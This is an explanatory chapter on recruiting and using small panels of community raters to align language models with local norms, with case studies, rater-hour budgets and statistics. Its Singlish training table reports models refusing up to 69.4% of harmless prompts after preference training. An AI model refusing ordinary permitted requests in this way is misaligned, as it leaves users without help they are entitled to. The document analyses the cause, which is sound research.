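1. Find local partners, such as universities and nonprofits, who know what would persuade people to take part.
2. Choose the subject areas, the topics within them and the professions that know those topics.
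3. Fix the types of harm to look for, such as misinformation or stereotypes, and the social characteristics involved, such as tribe, age or religion.
4. Train the experts in workshops and through an Android app.
5. Have them write and label queries in the app, which warns them about duplicates and irrelevant entries.
6. Pay them, or give them certificates and credit as authors.
7. Translate and check the queries, compare them with the target, and collect more if there are gaps.

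The team trained 259 people, and 155 experts wrote the 8,091 queries in the final collection, about 52 each. The experts included nurses, teachers, lawyers, bankers and religious leaders, and 54% were women. That is a better balance than Aya's, probably because the organizers picked people instead of taking whoever came.

Amplify defines experts as "individuals with some professional or academic expertise and, if possible, practical experience" of the topic. The argument for choosing them is that they have broader knowledge than an ordinary rater. A rater knows their own family's habits, while a midwife has worked with hundreds of families and can say which beliefs are common and which are dangerous. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, 2025), Google's announcement of the pilot, gives an example that few testers in California would have thought to ask about. Some Ugandan women eat a type of clay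 during pregnancy, a cultural practice with possible health risks.

The words "if possible" in the definition mattered because senior professionals were too busy, and the team instead recruited younger ones with advanced degrees and at least three years' work. Rashid and colleagues report that quality dropped slightly because people with longer experience knew the practical realities better. This is some evidence that the useful part of expertise was practical experience rather than the degree, although they give no measurement.

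Language was a bigger problem. Over 60% of the queries were in English, and the rest were split among Luganda, Swahili, Chichewa, Igbo, Akan and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the English queries dealt with formal matters like health, education and law, while those in African languages were more often about religion, social customs, work and money. Many participants would have preferred speaking to writing. A laboratory that recruits locally and with care but asks educated people to type may end up with just the concerns that such people put in writing.

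The experts also worked within limits set by others. The topics came largely from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, and Rashid and colleagues concede that the resulting list missed some of the role of traditional practice in health. Some people in Uganda feared repercussions if they wrote queries about sexual orientation. The task was to write questions likely to draw a harmful answer, which shows a laboratory where to look for problems, but somebody still has to decide what a good answer would be.

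Expert-built tests have become common in India. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of cultural understanding built with specialists in 12 languages and ten fields. In August 2026, the research group AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched a broader platform, Voice of India, whose subjects include legal reasoning, safety and cultural appropriateness, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). Specialists can settle what a festival commemorates, but a professor of history may be no better placed than anyone who celebrates it to judge whether an answer about it is appropriate.

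### When one expert can replace a crowd

Linguists have argued for decades about a similar problem. To show that a sentence is ungrammatical, a linguist has traditionally relied on their own judgment and perhaps that of a few colleagues. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) checked how often ordinary speakers agree with linguists' judgments. They drew about 150 pairs of English sentences at random from a decade of articles in a leading journal. In each pair, the linguist had marked one sentence as worse. 936 people with no special training rated the sentences or chose the better of two.

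The crowd agreed with the linguists about 95% of the time, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. FORRT, which tracks attempts to repeat published studies, lists a successful replication from 2016 in its entry for *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*. Some disagreements persisted. One linguist had accepted "There is likely to appear a man" and rejected "There is likely a man to appear", but the crowd consistently preferred the second. Sprouse and colleagues add that agreement doesn't prove either side right, since the experts and the crowd could share a mistake.

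The result is encouraging for a laboratory with few raters because it suggests that a few knowledgeable people can sometimes replace hundreds of respondents. But the linguists were answering a *rule question*, one about a community's shared norm, which a knowledgeable member can answer. An *opinion question*, one about how many members hold a view, needs a sample. An elder can probably say whether custom forbids naming the dead, but has no special insight into how many people under 30 still mind.

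Wrong expert judgements about English sentences are also likely to be noticed, because thousands of reviewers and readers speak the language. Linzen and Oseki suspected that this check was weaker for other languages. They picked 14 published judgements on Hebrew and 14 on Japanese that looked doubtful to them as native speakers, and tested them on 76 ordinary speakers of Hebrew and 98 of Japanese. Half of the Hebrew judgements and a third of the Japanese ones were not confirmed. Because the cases were chosen for being doubtful, these figures are not error rates for the two languages. The study does show that experts' mistakes in smaller communities can reach print, and that one other well-informed speaker is quite good at spotting them. Linzen and Oseki recommend open review by other linguists, with large experiments kept for disputed cases.

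One expert can stand in for many people when the question concerns a shared rule and another competent person has had a chance to object. In a community of 40,000, that second person may be harder to find than the first. This approach also suits custom less well than grammar, because an expert on custom may benefit from the rule they describe. An elder's standing may depend on whether the young respect elders, whereas a linguist gains nothing if speakers follow a rule about word order.

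### Participation without power

Supporters of participation argue that people who live under a rule should help make it, and that living in a community teaches things no profession does. Accuracy is not their main concern. They often cite the African network Masakhane. Over 400 participants from more than 20 countries joined without formal requirements, moved freely between translating, evaluating and building models, and voted on the agenda of their meetings. Birhane and colleagues report that the participants produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Participants could also object to what the project was doing, which Birhane and colleagues regard as central.

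Most rating work offers nothing like that. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of participation: work, in which people supply labor or data; consultation, in which a company asks for views during a short project; and justice, which involves a long partnership with real influence. They use "participation-washing" for passing off either of the first two as justice. They recommend seeking consent and paying for the work, designing each consultation for its setting, and speaking of justice only where the partnership is genuine and lasting.

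Birhane and colleagues point to British rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and used their involvement to claim legitimacy while requiring people to obey colonial rules. They observe that every invitation to participate leaves some people out, typically the poorest, the least literate and those without the right connections. They also argue that a consultation run by a private company cannot replace democratic politics.

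These critics object to who can change the outcome, and none of them wants less participation. The Quechua moderators, for example, took part every working day but had little say over the policy. Before recruiting anyone, a laboratory can check whether its raters would have a say by naming the rule that would change if they disagreed with it.

Sloane and colleagues accept that partnerships need constant upkeep and are hard to extend from one place to another. A laboratory that refused to act without one would leave its English-derived defaults in place for most of the world's languages, which is also a decision made without the people concerned. A short, paid consultation seems reasonable for correcting a default that the laboratory could reverse next month, such as a needless warning about a greeting, as long as nobody describes the result as the community's consent. Hired raters are not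 enough for the ceremonial story in the running example, because people cannot take it back once it has spread. The laboratory should find a body with recognized authority over such stories, and have the model decline to retell them until it does.

Experts may be educated, urban or from another ethnic group and still describe a rural custom accurately. That is a reason to consult them about what the custom is, but it doesn't give them standing to say that people want a chatbot to enforce it.

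### Communities without a language test

If a community has its own language, the laboratory can at least test whether a potential rater knows it. Deaf, autistic and religious people mostly write to a chatbot in the same language as everyone around them, so the laboratory needs another way to decide who counts as a member.

Many people who use a sign language see themselves as members of Deaf culture, often written with a capital D, while many who lost their hearing late in life do not. The two groups may want quite different answers to a question about cochlear implants, devices that give some deaf people a sense of sound. A hearing daughter of Deaf parents may sign fluently and know the community's manners better than a man who went deaf at 60. She could help with questions about the rules of etiquette, but she would be the wrong person to decide whether the model should describe deafness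 as something to cure.

If a laboratory required raters to show an autism diagnosis, it would exclude adults who never had access to one and some people who would rather not give a medical record to a technology company. Accepting people's own description is fairer but harder to verify. Parents and clinicians know a great deal and are often easier to find through established organizations, but their preferences can differ from those of autistic adults. For instance, many autistic adults prefer "autistic person", while professionals have often learned to say "person with autism". Autistic adults should decide the rule for how a model addresses them. For a child who does not speak or write, a parent may be the best source available, and the laboratory should record the answer as the parent's.

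Religions usually have officials who can state doctrine. A Catholic priest, for example, can explain accurately that the Church forbids contraception, but he is a less reliable guide to how a married Catholic would want the model to respond when she asks about side effects of the pill. Former members know both the doctrine and how members live, but some left because of a grievance, which may bias their account.

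In each case the laboratory should establish separately how a person belongs to the community and how they know the answer. It should ask for no more proof than the question requires. Where people could lose their job or safety for being members, demanding evidence will mostly drive away those with the most at stake.

### Raters who live elsewhere

Linzen and Oseki required their Hebrew and Japanese speakers to have lived in Israel or Japan for the first 13 years of their lives, apart from short breaks, and to have parents who spoke the language to them. This rule suits grammar, which people absorb as children. It works less well for norms, because it would admit someone who emigrated 30 years ago and exclude someone who arrived at 14 and never left.

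Recent residence usually matters more when choosing people to judge a community's norms. Facebook's Burmese reviewers in Ireland, many of whom had left Myanmar long before, could have missed new ways people there insulted each other online. An emigrant may also remember a custom as stricter than it is now, or may have become less strict about it while living abroad.

Still, emigrants are sometimes the only people available. War ended the Burmese contributions to Aya. Rashid and colleagues note that legal requirements may rule out direct payment to experts in Brazil, and the Ugandans who feared writing about sexual orientation might have written freely if they had lived in Toronto. A laboratory can sensibly ask residents about current custom and slang, and emigrants about subjects that residents cannot safely discuss. It should note the year each rater last lived in the community. Emigrants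 use the model too, and where their norms have diverged from those of residents, it may be better to treat them as a related community than as a substitute for residents.

### Recruiting for the four-rater community

The laboratory in the example can probably enlarge its panel most cheaply by dropping requirements. Of the 8,000 adults who read the language with ease, three-quarters were excluded because they could not follow instructions in the laboratory's working language. If the laboratory pays for a translation of the instructions and the later fractions stay the same, the panel grows from four to 16. If it also lets people listen and speak instead of reading and writing, it can start from all 24,000 adults and might reach 48. Both figures are optimistic, because people who know only the local language are probably less likely to be online. The laboratory could reach some of the people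 who are offline by paying one of its present raters extra to phone them, read the model's answers aloud and record their replies.

It should then look for people likely to know the answers to its most pressing questions. For the names of the dead, that could be the announcer who reads funeral notices on local radio, or somebody who leads burials. A midwife would know how families talk about pregnancy, and a 19-year-old would be a better judge of the reclaimed insult than any elder. If possible, two people should answer each rule question independently, so that one can catch the other's mistake.

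Before approaching potential raters, the laboratory should find out whether the community has a council, a language committee or some other body that people recognize. It can ask that body whether outsiders may raise these subjects at all, and invite it to suggest raters. The laboratory should not let the body choose the whole panel, since a panel chosen by one body tends to share its views. Each of the four raters can also suggest someone from outside their own family and district.

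Every rater should get the same hourly rate, including for time spent explaining why they will not answer. The laboratory needs a short record of each rater's district, rough age, last year of residence and how they came to join. It should start with the rater who said the model may write a dead person's name, and ask where they live and whose death they had in mind.

The search should also have an end date, perhaps six weeks away. If nobody else has joined by then, the laboratory goes ahead with four raters and keeps a list of the people it failed to find.

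## Using a few people's hours well

If the search ends with the same four raters and each can spare ten hours, the laboratory has 40 hours of their time. It could use all 40 to collect preference data by having the raters choose between pairs of answers. That would produce several hundred choices, easily enough to change the model, but the staff might still not know what the community's norms are.

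### What a rater can produce in an hour

A label on a single answer, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", is the quickest feedback to ask for. If a short answer takes a minute or two to label, a rater can label 30 to 60 in an hour. But a label doesn't record why the rater chose it. A rater who rejects a funeral notice may object to the dead woman's name, a missing mention of her family, or the spelling.

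A choice between two answers takes longer, because the rater has to read both. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) had five native speakers of Norwegian each compare 300 pairs of long answers. This took each speaker 15 to 20 hours, or 15 to 20 choices an hour. The speakers only had to decide which answer read more naturally, so choices about a delicate custom may go more slowly.

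A choice can reveal a norm only if the two answers differ on it. If both drafts of a funeral notice open with the dead person's name, a rater who thinks neither should can't show that by choosing between them. Answers that do differ usually differ in several ways. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologizes for not speaking the language and asks for English. The other is longer, picks out the two unknown words and asks for context. The rater preferred the longer reply, writing that the short one sounded snarky and that asking for English was dismissive. An outsider who saw only the choice might conclude that people want more detail.

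Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such reasons, along with people's general statements about how AI should behave, into a list of ten principles. They built a second list from choices without reasons. Of 51 people who compared the lists, 41 personally preferred the first. Another 50 people, who saw the principles one at a time, had no clear preference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of reasons, since half the principles on the first list came from the general statements. Still, the example is a good argument for asking raters for a sentence of explanation, which takes little time.

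A corrected answer, like those the Icelandic volunteers wrote, shows what the model should have said. The laboratory can also pair it with the original as preference data. A rater might correct six answers an hour. But people correct everything they notice, so the laboratory can't tell corrections about custom from corrections of grammar unless the rater marks which is which. It helps to have somebody else fix the grammar first.

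Raters can also write test questions, each with a note of what a good answer must include or avoid. Perhaps six an hour is realistic here too. The laboratory can reuse a test question every time it changes the model, whereas a rater's choice between two answers soon goes out of date. Raters may also raise subjects that nobody at the laboratory would have thought of, as the Ugandan experts did with eating clay in pregnancy. Their questions don't, however, show how often a subject comes up in ordinary use.

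### Getting from discussion to rules

Discussing a case takes far more time than labelling it, but it lets people explain where a norm stops applying and respond to one another's reasons. In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people in the United States: 12 women, nine Latina/o/x participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians.

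For each of these groups, four specialists in abusive speech listed harmful themes. A language model generated dialogues on the themes, and the researchers picked ones that looked borderline. Participants spent about half an hour rating six to nine dialogues and giving their reasons. They then discussed the same dialogues for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated each again, anonymously. Two researchers turned the objections into rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said. For example, one participant's complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental to the user.

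The researchers sorted the resulting 38 rules by theme and compared them with the rules developers had published for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Impartiality made up 21% of the participants' rules, 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Avoiding harm made up 11% of the participants' rules and between 31% and 73% of the developers'. The difference in harm rules is hard to interpret because the researchers had left out the most toxic dialogues, which gave participants less reason to ask for such rules. The rules specific to one community are more useful evidence. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin color.

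Participants gave 88 hours in total, including preparation. That is 1.2 to 1.8 hours per discussed case and 2.3 hours per rule, not counting the time of the moderator, specialists and researchers. At that rate, 40 hours would yield about 17 rules. But many of STELA's rules were general, such as supporting factual statements with sources, and a laboratory could have written those without asking anyone. The number of new local rules would probably be much smaller.

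STELA's participants did not choose the dialogues, propose rules or try to reach agreement, and Bergman and colleagues leave open whether the resulting rules reduce harm better than developers' own. Later projects give groups more of a say. *CALMA* (2025) describes a process for finding out which values matter to a group before asking where it stands on each, and points out that STELA's themes were fixed in advance. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* is a framework any group can use to write principles and shape an open model with them.

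A laboratory working with a small community would have to change STELA's method by giving more weight to the raters' private ratings before the discussion than to their ratings after it. DeepMind's participants were strangers identified by two letters, but in a community of 40,000 the four raters may well know each other, and the youngest may not contradict an elder.

The last thing to ask for is a drafted rule with reasons. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for national AI models, with Denmark as its example. Each provision has a source, a justification and one of three statuses. It is settled if nobody has a material objection, contested if a real disagreement remains after discussion, and underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave the matter to be worked out in use. A contested provision keeps the minority's wording beside the main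 one. The same people should draft both versions, since otherwise the minority's is likely to be worse written.

A disagreement counts as contested only if it concerns values rather than facts and is shared by a group rather than held by one person. The one rater who would allow the use of a dead person's name justifies minority wording only if others in the same district agree, which a yes or no answer can't show. Each rule should also include the cases that led to it, because the rule alone loses detail. Four people can agree that the model should "show respect for the dead" and still disagree about every actual funeral notice.

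### Choosing what to show

With so few hours, it seems wasteful to show raters items at random. Marivate's survey describes two ways of choosing them.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, looks for the questions that best separate good models from bad ones. In a common version, the chance that a model passes a question is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates models near that difficulty. Suppose two versions of a model have abilities of 0 and 1, and a question has a difficulty of 0.5. If $a$ is 2, the weaker version passes 27% of the time and the stronger one 73%. If $a$ is 0.5, they pass 44% and 56% of the time, and grading their answers reveals little about which is better.

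As Marivate notes, however, estimating $a$ and $b$ requires an initial pool of ratings, which the languages with the fewest resources don't have. Grading ten models' answers to 40 questions would take 400 labels, or roughly 7 to 13 of the 40 hours, before the method saved any time. The method also places all models on one scale of ability, but a model that answers questions about mourning customs well may answer questions about greetings badly.

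Active learning picks the items on which the model is uncertain, or whose labels would change the model most, and repeats the selection as labels arrive. It also needs some ratings to begin with, because a model that has learned nothing from a community can be confident and wrong. Selecting for uncertainty would miss the model's habit of opening with the dead person's name, which is the default that most needs checking.

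Even where a model already knows the language well, the gains from active learning may be small. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with one form of active learning when training models of up to seven billion parameters. The active method chose prompts for which the model's answers were most uncertain, then pairs of answers that the model scored very differently. It gave no consistent advantage and took about 20 times as long per round, though it did prevent some training runs with the weakest model from collapsing.

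The extra time matters little to a laboratory short of raters, because it is computing time, not raters' time. The lack of any gain per label is more discouraging. But all the labels came from *model judges*, language models used in place of human raters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with four people and a custom the model has never encountered. For a first round, the laboratory can rely on its own ranking of harm and likely error, and add a few real requests drawn at random in case the ranking missed something.

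### How few examples can change a model

In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) changed two mid-sized models with 50 annotated examples each and no retraining. They ran each example through the model with and without a written comment expressing a particular point of view. They recorded how the comment changed the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a program that re-expresses the activity as a long list of features, most of them zero. They then averaged the 50 differences and added the average whenever the model read something new. This technique, called steering, nudges the model as if the comment were always there.

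Steering brought Llama's spread of answers to international opinion survey questions closer to real people's, reducing the distance from 0.345 with no examples (zero-shot) to 0.291. With three examples in the prompt (few-shot), the distance was 0.347. Steering with 150 examples was no better than with 50. The results for hate speech are mixed, although Luo and colleagues describe a consistent improvement over both baselines. Steering raised Llama's score for finding violations from 15.3 to 30.4, while three examples in the prompt raised it to 33.0. Steering lowered Gemma's score from 36.8 to 21.4. Steering also produced more nonsensical answers, and Luo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't improve a model's understanding of the task.

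A larger experiment on Singlish is more informative about which examples to collect. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, trained a Southeast Asian version of Llama to stop producing toxic Singlish. They compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
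- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a mark of good or bad on each answer, so it can also use answers that have no partner.

They trained each model on 25,000 examples built from posts on Singaporean forums, with refusals written by GPT-4o. They then tested it on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
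| None | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO with unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 30.6% |

DPO scores very badly here, but the last row shows that much of the problem comes from the data. Lim and colleagues had pairs only for unsafe prompts, so DPO's training data included no harmless requests with helpful answers. When they restricted KTO's data in the same way, it also began refusing harmless requests. A laboratory that asks raters only about the model's mistakes can expect a similar result.

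The toxicity figures are less reliable. Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The same model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, so the automatic classifiers that scored it must have labeled at least 8.3% of its answers as both refusals and toxic. They may have flagged offensive words that the refusals repeated.

Training on translated answers tends to make a model write stiffly, and in a small language the available model judges often write badly too. Samuel and colleagues avoided both problems in Norwegian. They started with a model that already wrote Norwegian well, taught it to follow instructions with 1,000 English examples, and then trained it on its own Norwegian answers, scored by a model judge. The model stayed fluent because it never imitated the judge's writing. Native speakers preferred its answers to those of a model trained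 on translations in 67.5% of comparisons, and to the judge's own answers in 91.8%. Models trained with eight different judges all scored between 92 and 94 for fluency, although the judges' own scores ranged from 39 to 84.

The judges all understood Norwegian well, and the model had already learned from a lot of Norwegian text. A language with 40,000 speakers may have neither advantage. The judge also determines which answers count as good. If it gives high scores to answers that put a dead person's name in the first line, the model will learn to do the same, and its fluent writing will make the mistake harder for an outsider to notice.

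These experiments suggest that a model can change after far fewer examples than it takes to tell whether the change was right. At the Norwegian pace, four raters could make 50 choices in less than an hour each, and OpenAI said that 100 examples were enough for Icelandic. If all four raters came from one district, the model would just as readily adopt that district's custom for everybody. A better score from the same source that guided the training doesn't show that the change was right either. In some of the runs by Oh and colleagues, a weak judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 90% of the time while the model's accuracy on general tests dropped by over ten percentage points. The laboratory therefore needs to spend some of the raters' hours on questions that it keeps out of training, even though four people's answers are limited evidence.

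### Forty hours in the four-rater community

The plan below gives each rater ten hours. The figures for cases and choices are based on the STELA and Norwegian rates, and the figures for writing and correcting are based on an assumed rate of six items an hour.

| Task | Hours per rater | Total hours | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private interview | 1 | 4 | Missing subjects, revised estimates of harm |
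| Writing test questions | 2 | 8 | 48 questions |
| Rating and discussing cases, in two sessions | 4 | 16 | 12 to 18 cases with reasons |
| Reviewing draft rules | 1 | 4 | A few rules with reasons and objections |
| Correcting answers | 1.5 | 6 | 36 answers |
| Comparing old and new answers | 0.5 | 2 | 30 to 40 choices |

The interviews and test questions come first, so that raters describe what they know before hearing one another. The discussions should follow soon, because any of the four raters may drop out.

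About half the cases should concern the names of the dead, which ranked highest. It helps to change one detail at a time from case to case. The raters might consider a funeral notice for a man who died last week, the same notice when his widow has typed his name herself, a family history that mentions him 20 years later, a government form that requires his name, and a message to a living person with the same name. If the rater who said yes was thinking only of the family history, the disagreement disappears. If that rater would also print the name in the funeral notice, the staff should ask whether others in the same district would too.

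The ceremonial story stays out of the sessions, though the staff can ask privately who has authority over it.

After the discussions, the staff draft the rules and read them back to each rater separately. The laboratory then sets aside 24 of the 48 test questions and has the raters correct the model's answers to the other 24. The raters use their remaining 12 corrections on ordinary requests that mention living people, where the right answer usually includes the name. Without these 12, the model might stop naming anybody, much as the Singlish models began refusing harmless requests.

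Once the laboratory has trained the model, the raters compare the model's old and new answers to the 24 questions the laboratory set aside, without knowing which is which. Nobody judges a question they wrote. The raters have time to judge every question once and at least six of them a second time. The second judgements should go to the questions about names. If the raters prefer the old answers, the laboratory should not release the new version. It will have used up the raters' hours, but it can try again with the rules and reasons it collected.

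## What three to ten raters can establish

However the laboratory uses its raters' hours, it still has to decide how far to rely on four people. Three noes and one yes are almost useless for estimating how many people in the community object to the model writing a dead person's name, but they could be quite strong evidence of what the custom is.

### Three out of four as a survey

How many of the 40,000 members would object to seeing the name is an opinion question. Suppose that a share $p$ of them would, and that the laboratory picked its raters at random. The chance that exactly $x$ of $n$ raters object is then

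$$\binom{n}{x}\,p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

where the first term counts the ways of choosing which $x$ raters object.

An exact 95% interval for $p$ excludes values that would make the observed result too unlikely. It excludes a low $p$ if three or more objections out of four would occur less than 2.5% of the time, so the lower limit solves $4p^3(1-p)+p^4=0.025$, which gives 19%. It excludes a high $p$ if three or fewer objections would occur less than 2.5% of the time, so the upper limit solves $1-p^4=0.025$, which gives 99%. The objectors could be anywhere from about a fifth of the community to nearly all of it. Even if all four raters had objected, the lower limit would rise only to 40%.

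A laboratory might settle for less and hope that most of its raters are at least on the same side as most of the community. If 60% of the community objects, the majority of three random raters gets this wrong when none or only one of them objects:

$$0.4^3+3(0.6)(0.4^2)=0.352$$

With five raters, the majority is wrong when none, one or two object:

$$0.4^5+5(0.6)(0.4^4)+10(0.6^2)(0.4^3)=0.317$$

Finding two more raters might take weeks in a small community, and it would reduce the chance of error only from 35% to 32%.

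Small panels also miss whole groups. If a group makes up 10% of the community, each random rater has a 90% chance of coming from outside it. A panel of three therefore has a $0.9^3$, or 73%, chance of including nobody from the group. The table gives the same calculation for larger panels.

| Random raters | Majority is wrong when 60% hold a view | A 10% group is absent | Lower limit for the community's share if all raters agree |
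|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 73% | 29% |
| 5 | 32% | 59% | 48% |
| 9 | 27% | 39% | 66% |
| 65 | 5% | 0.1% | 94% |

Small panels do much better when opinion is lopsided. If 95% of the community objects, the majority of three random raters gets the community's view wrong less than 1% of the time. But the laboratory doesn't know beforehand whether opinion is lopsided, and three or four answers are too few to establish that. All these figures assume random selection, but real panels of this size consist of whoever the laboratory could reach, which adds errors that the interval does not cover.

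### Why more items do not help

Asking each rater to judge more answers covers more prompts, but it can't fully make up for having so few raters. A strict rater tends to be strict throughout, so each new rating from the same person partly repeats the earlier ones. Suppose a laboratory wants to know what share of its model's answers the community would accept, and three raters each mark 500 answers as acceptable or not. Those 1,500 ratings give less information about the community than 1,500 ratings from different people would.

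The *within-rater correlation*, $r$, measures this repetition. If it is 0, one rating reveals nothing about the same rater's next one, and if it is 1, the first rating determines all the others. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single rating. When a rater judges $m$ items, each rating contributes its own variance and shares $r\sigma^2$ with each of the other $m-1$. The average of the rater's judgements therefore has a variance of

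$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

Averaging over $k$ independent raters divides this by $k$. An average of $n$ fully independent ratings would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the *effective number of ratings*, which is how many independent ratings the whole set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $k/r$ but never exceeds it. With three raters and a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 30. The 1,500 ratings are equivalent to $1500/50.9$, or about 29, independent ratings. The laboratory would have had the equivalent of about 25 after each rater had rated 50 items, so the remaining 1,350 ratings add the equivalent of about four.

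Spreading the same number of ratings across more people would make a large difference. If the correlation is still 0.1, 150 ratings are worth 25 independent ones if three raters give them, 63 if ten do, and 107 if 30 do.

For norms, the correlation between one rater's judgments is probably well above 0.1. Someone from a district where people freely name the dead will accept a dead person's name in a funeral notice, a news summary and a family history. If the four raters each judge six such cases and the correlation is 0.8, their 24 ratings provide about as much information as 4.8 independent ratings, or slightly more than one per rater.

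Extra items still have other uses, such as showing where a custom stops applying.

### Ranking answers, and communities of a dozen

Sometimes the laboratory only needs to know which answers are better than others. A strict rater then does little harm, because strictness lowers every score by about the same amount. What matters is how similarly the raters order the answers. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two raters' scores across the same items, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average score from $k$ raters:

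$$R_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Reliability here is the correlation to expect between one panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size from the same pool of people. If $\rho$, the correlation between two individual raters' scores, is 0.3, four raters have a reliability of 0.63 and ten have 0.81. Each new rater adds less than the one before, but reliability doesn't level off at a low ceiling as it does when only items are added.

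A ranking can be highly reliable and still be wrong for the whole community. Four neighbors whose rankings correlate at 0.9 would have a reliability of 0.97, meaning that another four people from the same street would rank the answers in nearly the same way. But people from across the river might rank them very differently.

Some communities are so small that the laboratory can ask most of their members. Sampling error then shrinks, because fewer people remain whose views are unknown. For a community of $N$ people of whom $n$ answer, the *finite-population correction* multiplies the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, by

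$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

When raters make up a large share of a community, the finite population correction lowers the standard error. It multiplies the error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where n is the number of raters and N is the size of the community. For four people out of 40,000, the factor is 0.99996, which has almost no effect. Reaching 60 of a language's 300 remaining speakers would reduce the error by only about 10%, but if a language has 12 speakers left and nine of them answer, the error falls by almost half.

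With 12 speakers, simple counting may be better still. If six of the nine who answered object to the name, then between six and nine of all 12 object (50% to 75%), whatever the other three think. The correction assumes that those three are missing by chance, but they may be too ill to answer or may find the question itself offensive. The range from counting allows for both possibilities.

### How many ratings an item needs

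AI researchers face a version of this problem when testing models in widely spoken languages. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item. They compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. Both plans produce 1,000 ratings, but only the second shows how much people disagree about a dish.

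In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated the choice with two imaginary models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as human ratings and one that was worse by a known amount. They looked for the test that needed the fewest ratings to tell them apart, using the usual standard that chance alone should produce such a result less than 5% of the time. To make the simulation realistic, they fitted it to five sets of real ratings on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety.

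The best design depended on how the test scored the models. When the test compared a model with the raters' majority vote, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five cases, with the rest of the budget going to more items. When it compared the full spread of answers, Pandita and colleagues needed only 250 to 1,000 ratings in total, but the best designs had between 40 and 240 ratings per item. They generally advise collecting more than ten ratings per item.

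Other studies disagree on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of translation systems were consistently more stable when raters judged each document once than when they judged half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even the few datasets with several ratings per item don't have enough. On one measure of average error, Homan and colleagues got the best results with 50 or 100 ratings per item in six of seven datasets. The studies probably differ because of the tasks involved. People who rate translations mostly look for the same faults, so a second opinion adds little, whereas people who rate offensive speech often disagree for good reasons.

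Four raters can't carry out either plan. Forty ratings per item require 40 people. With one rating per item, each of the four raters would have to supply hundreds of ratings, but the simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person.

### Tracking the same raters across items

In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues, from the same group, dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used three datasets that identify who gave each rating. In DICES, 123 people judged all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, with the same people rating all 20 comments in each batch. In D3code, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness.

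They created thousands of imaginary tests by drawing repeatedly from the real ratings, using three schemes:

- The first draws a set of items and a set of raters, and keeps each rater's judgements on all the items. A strict rater therefore stays strict throughout the test. This requires everyone to have rated everything, as in DICES.
- The second draws new raters for each item from those who rated it, so it ignores any habits that carry over. They applied this to all three datasets.
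- The third draws whole batches, then items and raters within each batch. It suits Toxicity, where a group of people shared each batch.

As before, one imaginary model matched the human ratings. To make the other one worse, they scrambled 30% of its responses.

For Toxicity, taking account of the batches raised the necessary budget from 500 ratings to 2,500 on four of the eight measures, including agreement with the majority vote, and to 1,000 on three others. For DICES, most budgets stayed the same but the evidence became weaker. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (how often chance alone would produce such a gap) for majority-vote accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With only 20% of the responses scrambled, which makes the models harder to tell apart, 25,000 ratings seemed to be enough when the analysis ignored who gave them, but no budget up to 50,000 was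 enough when it took the raters into account.

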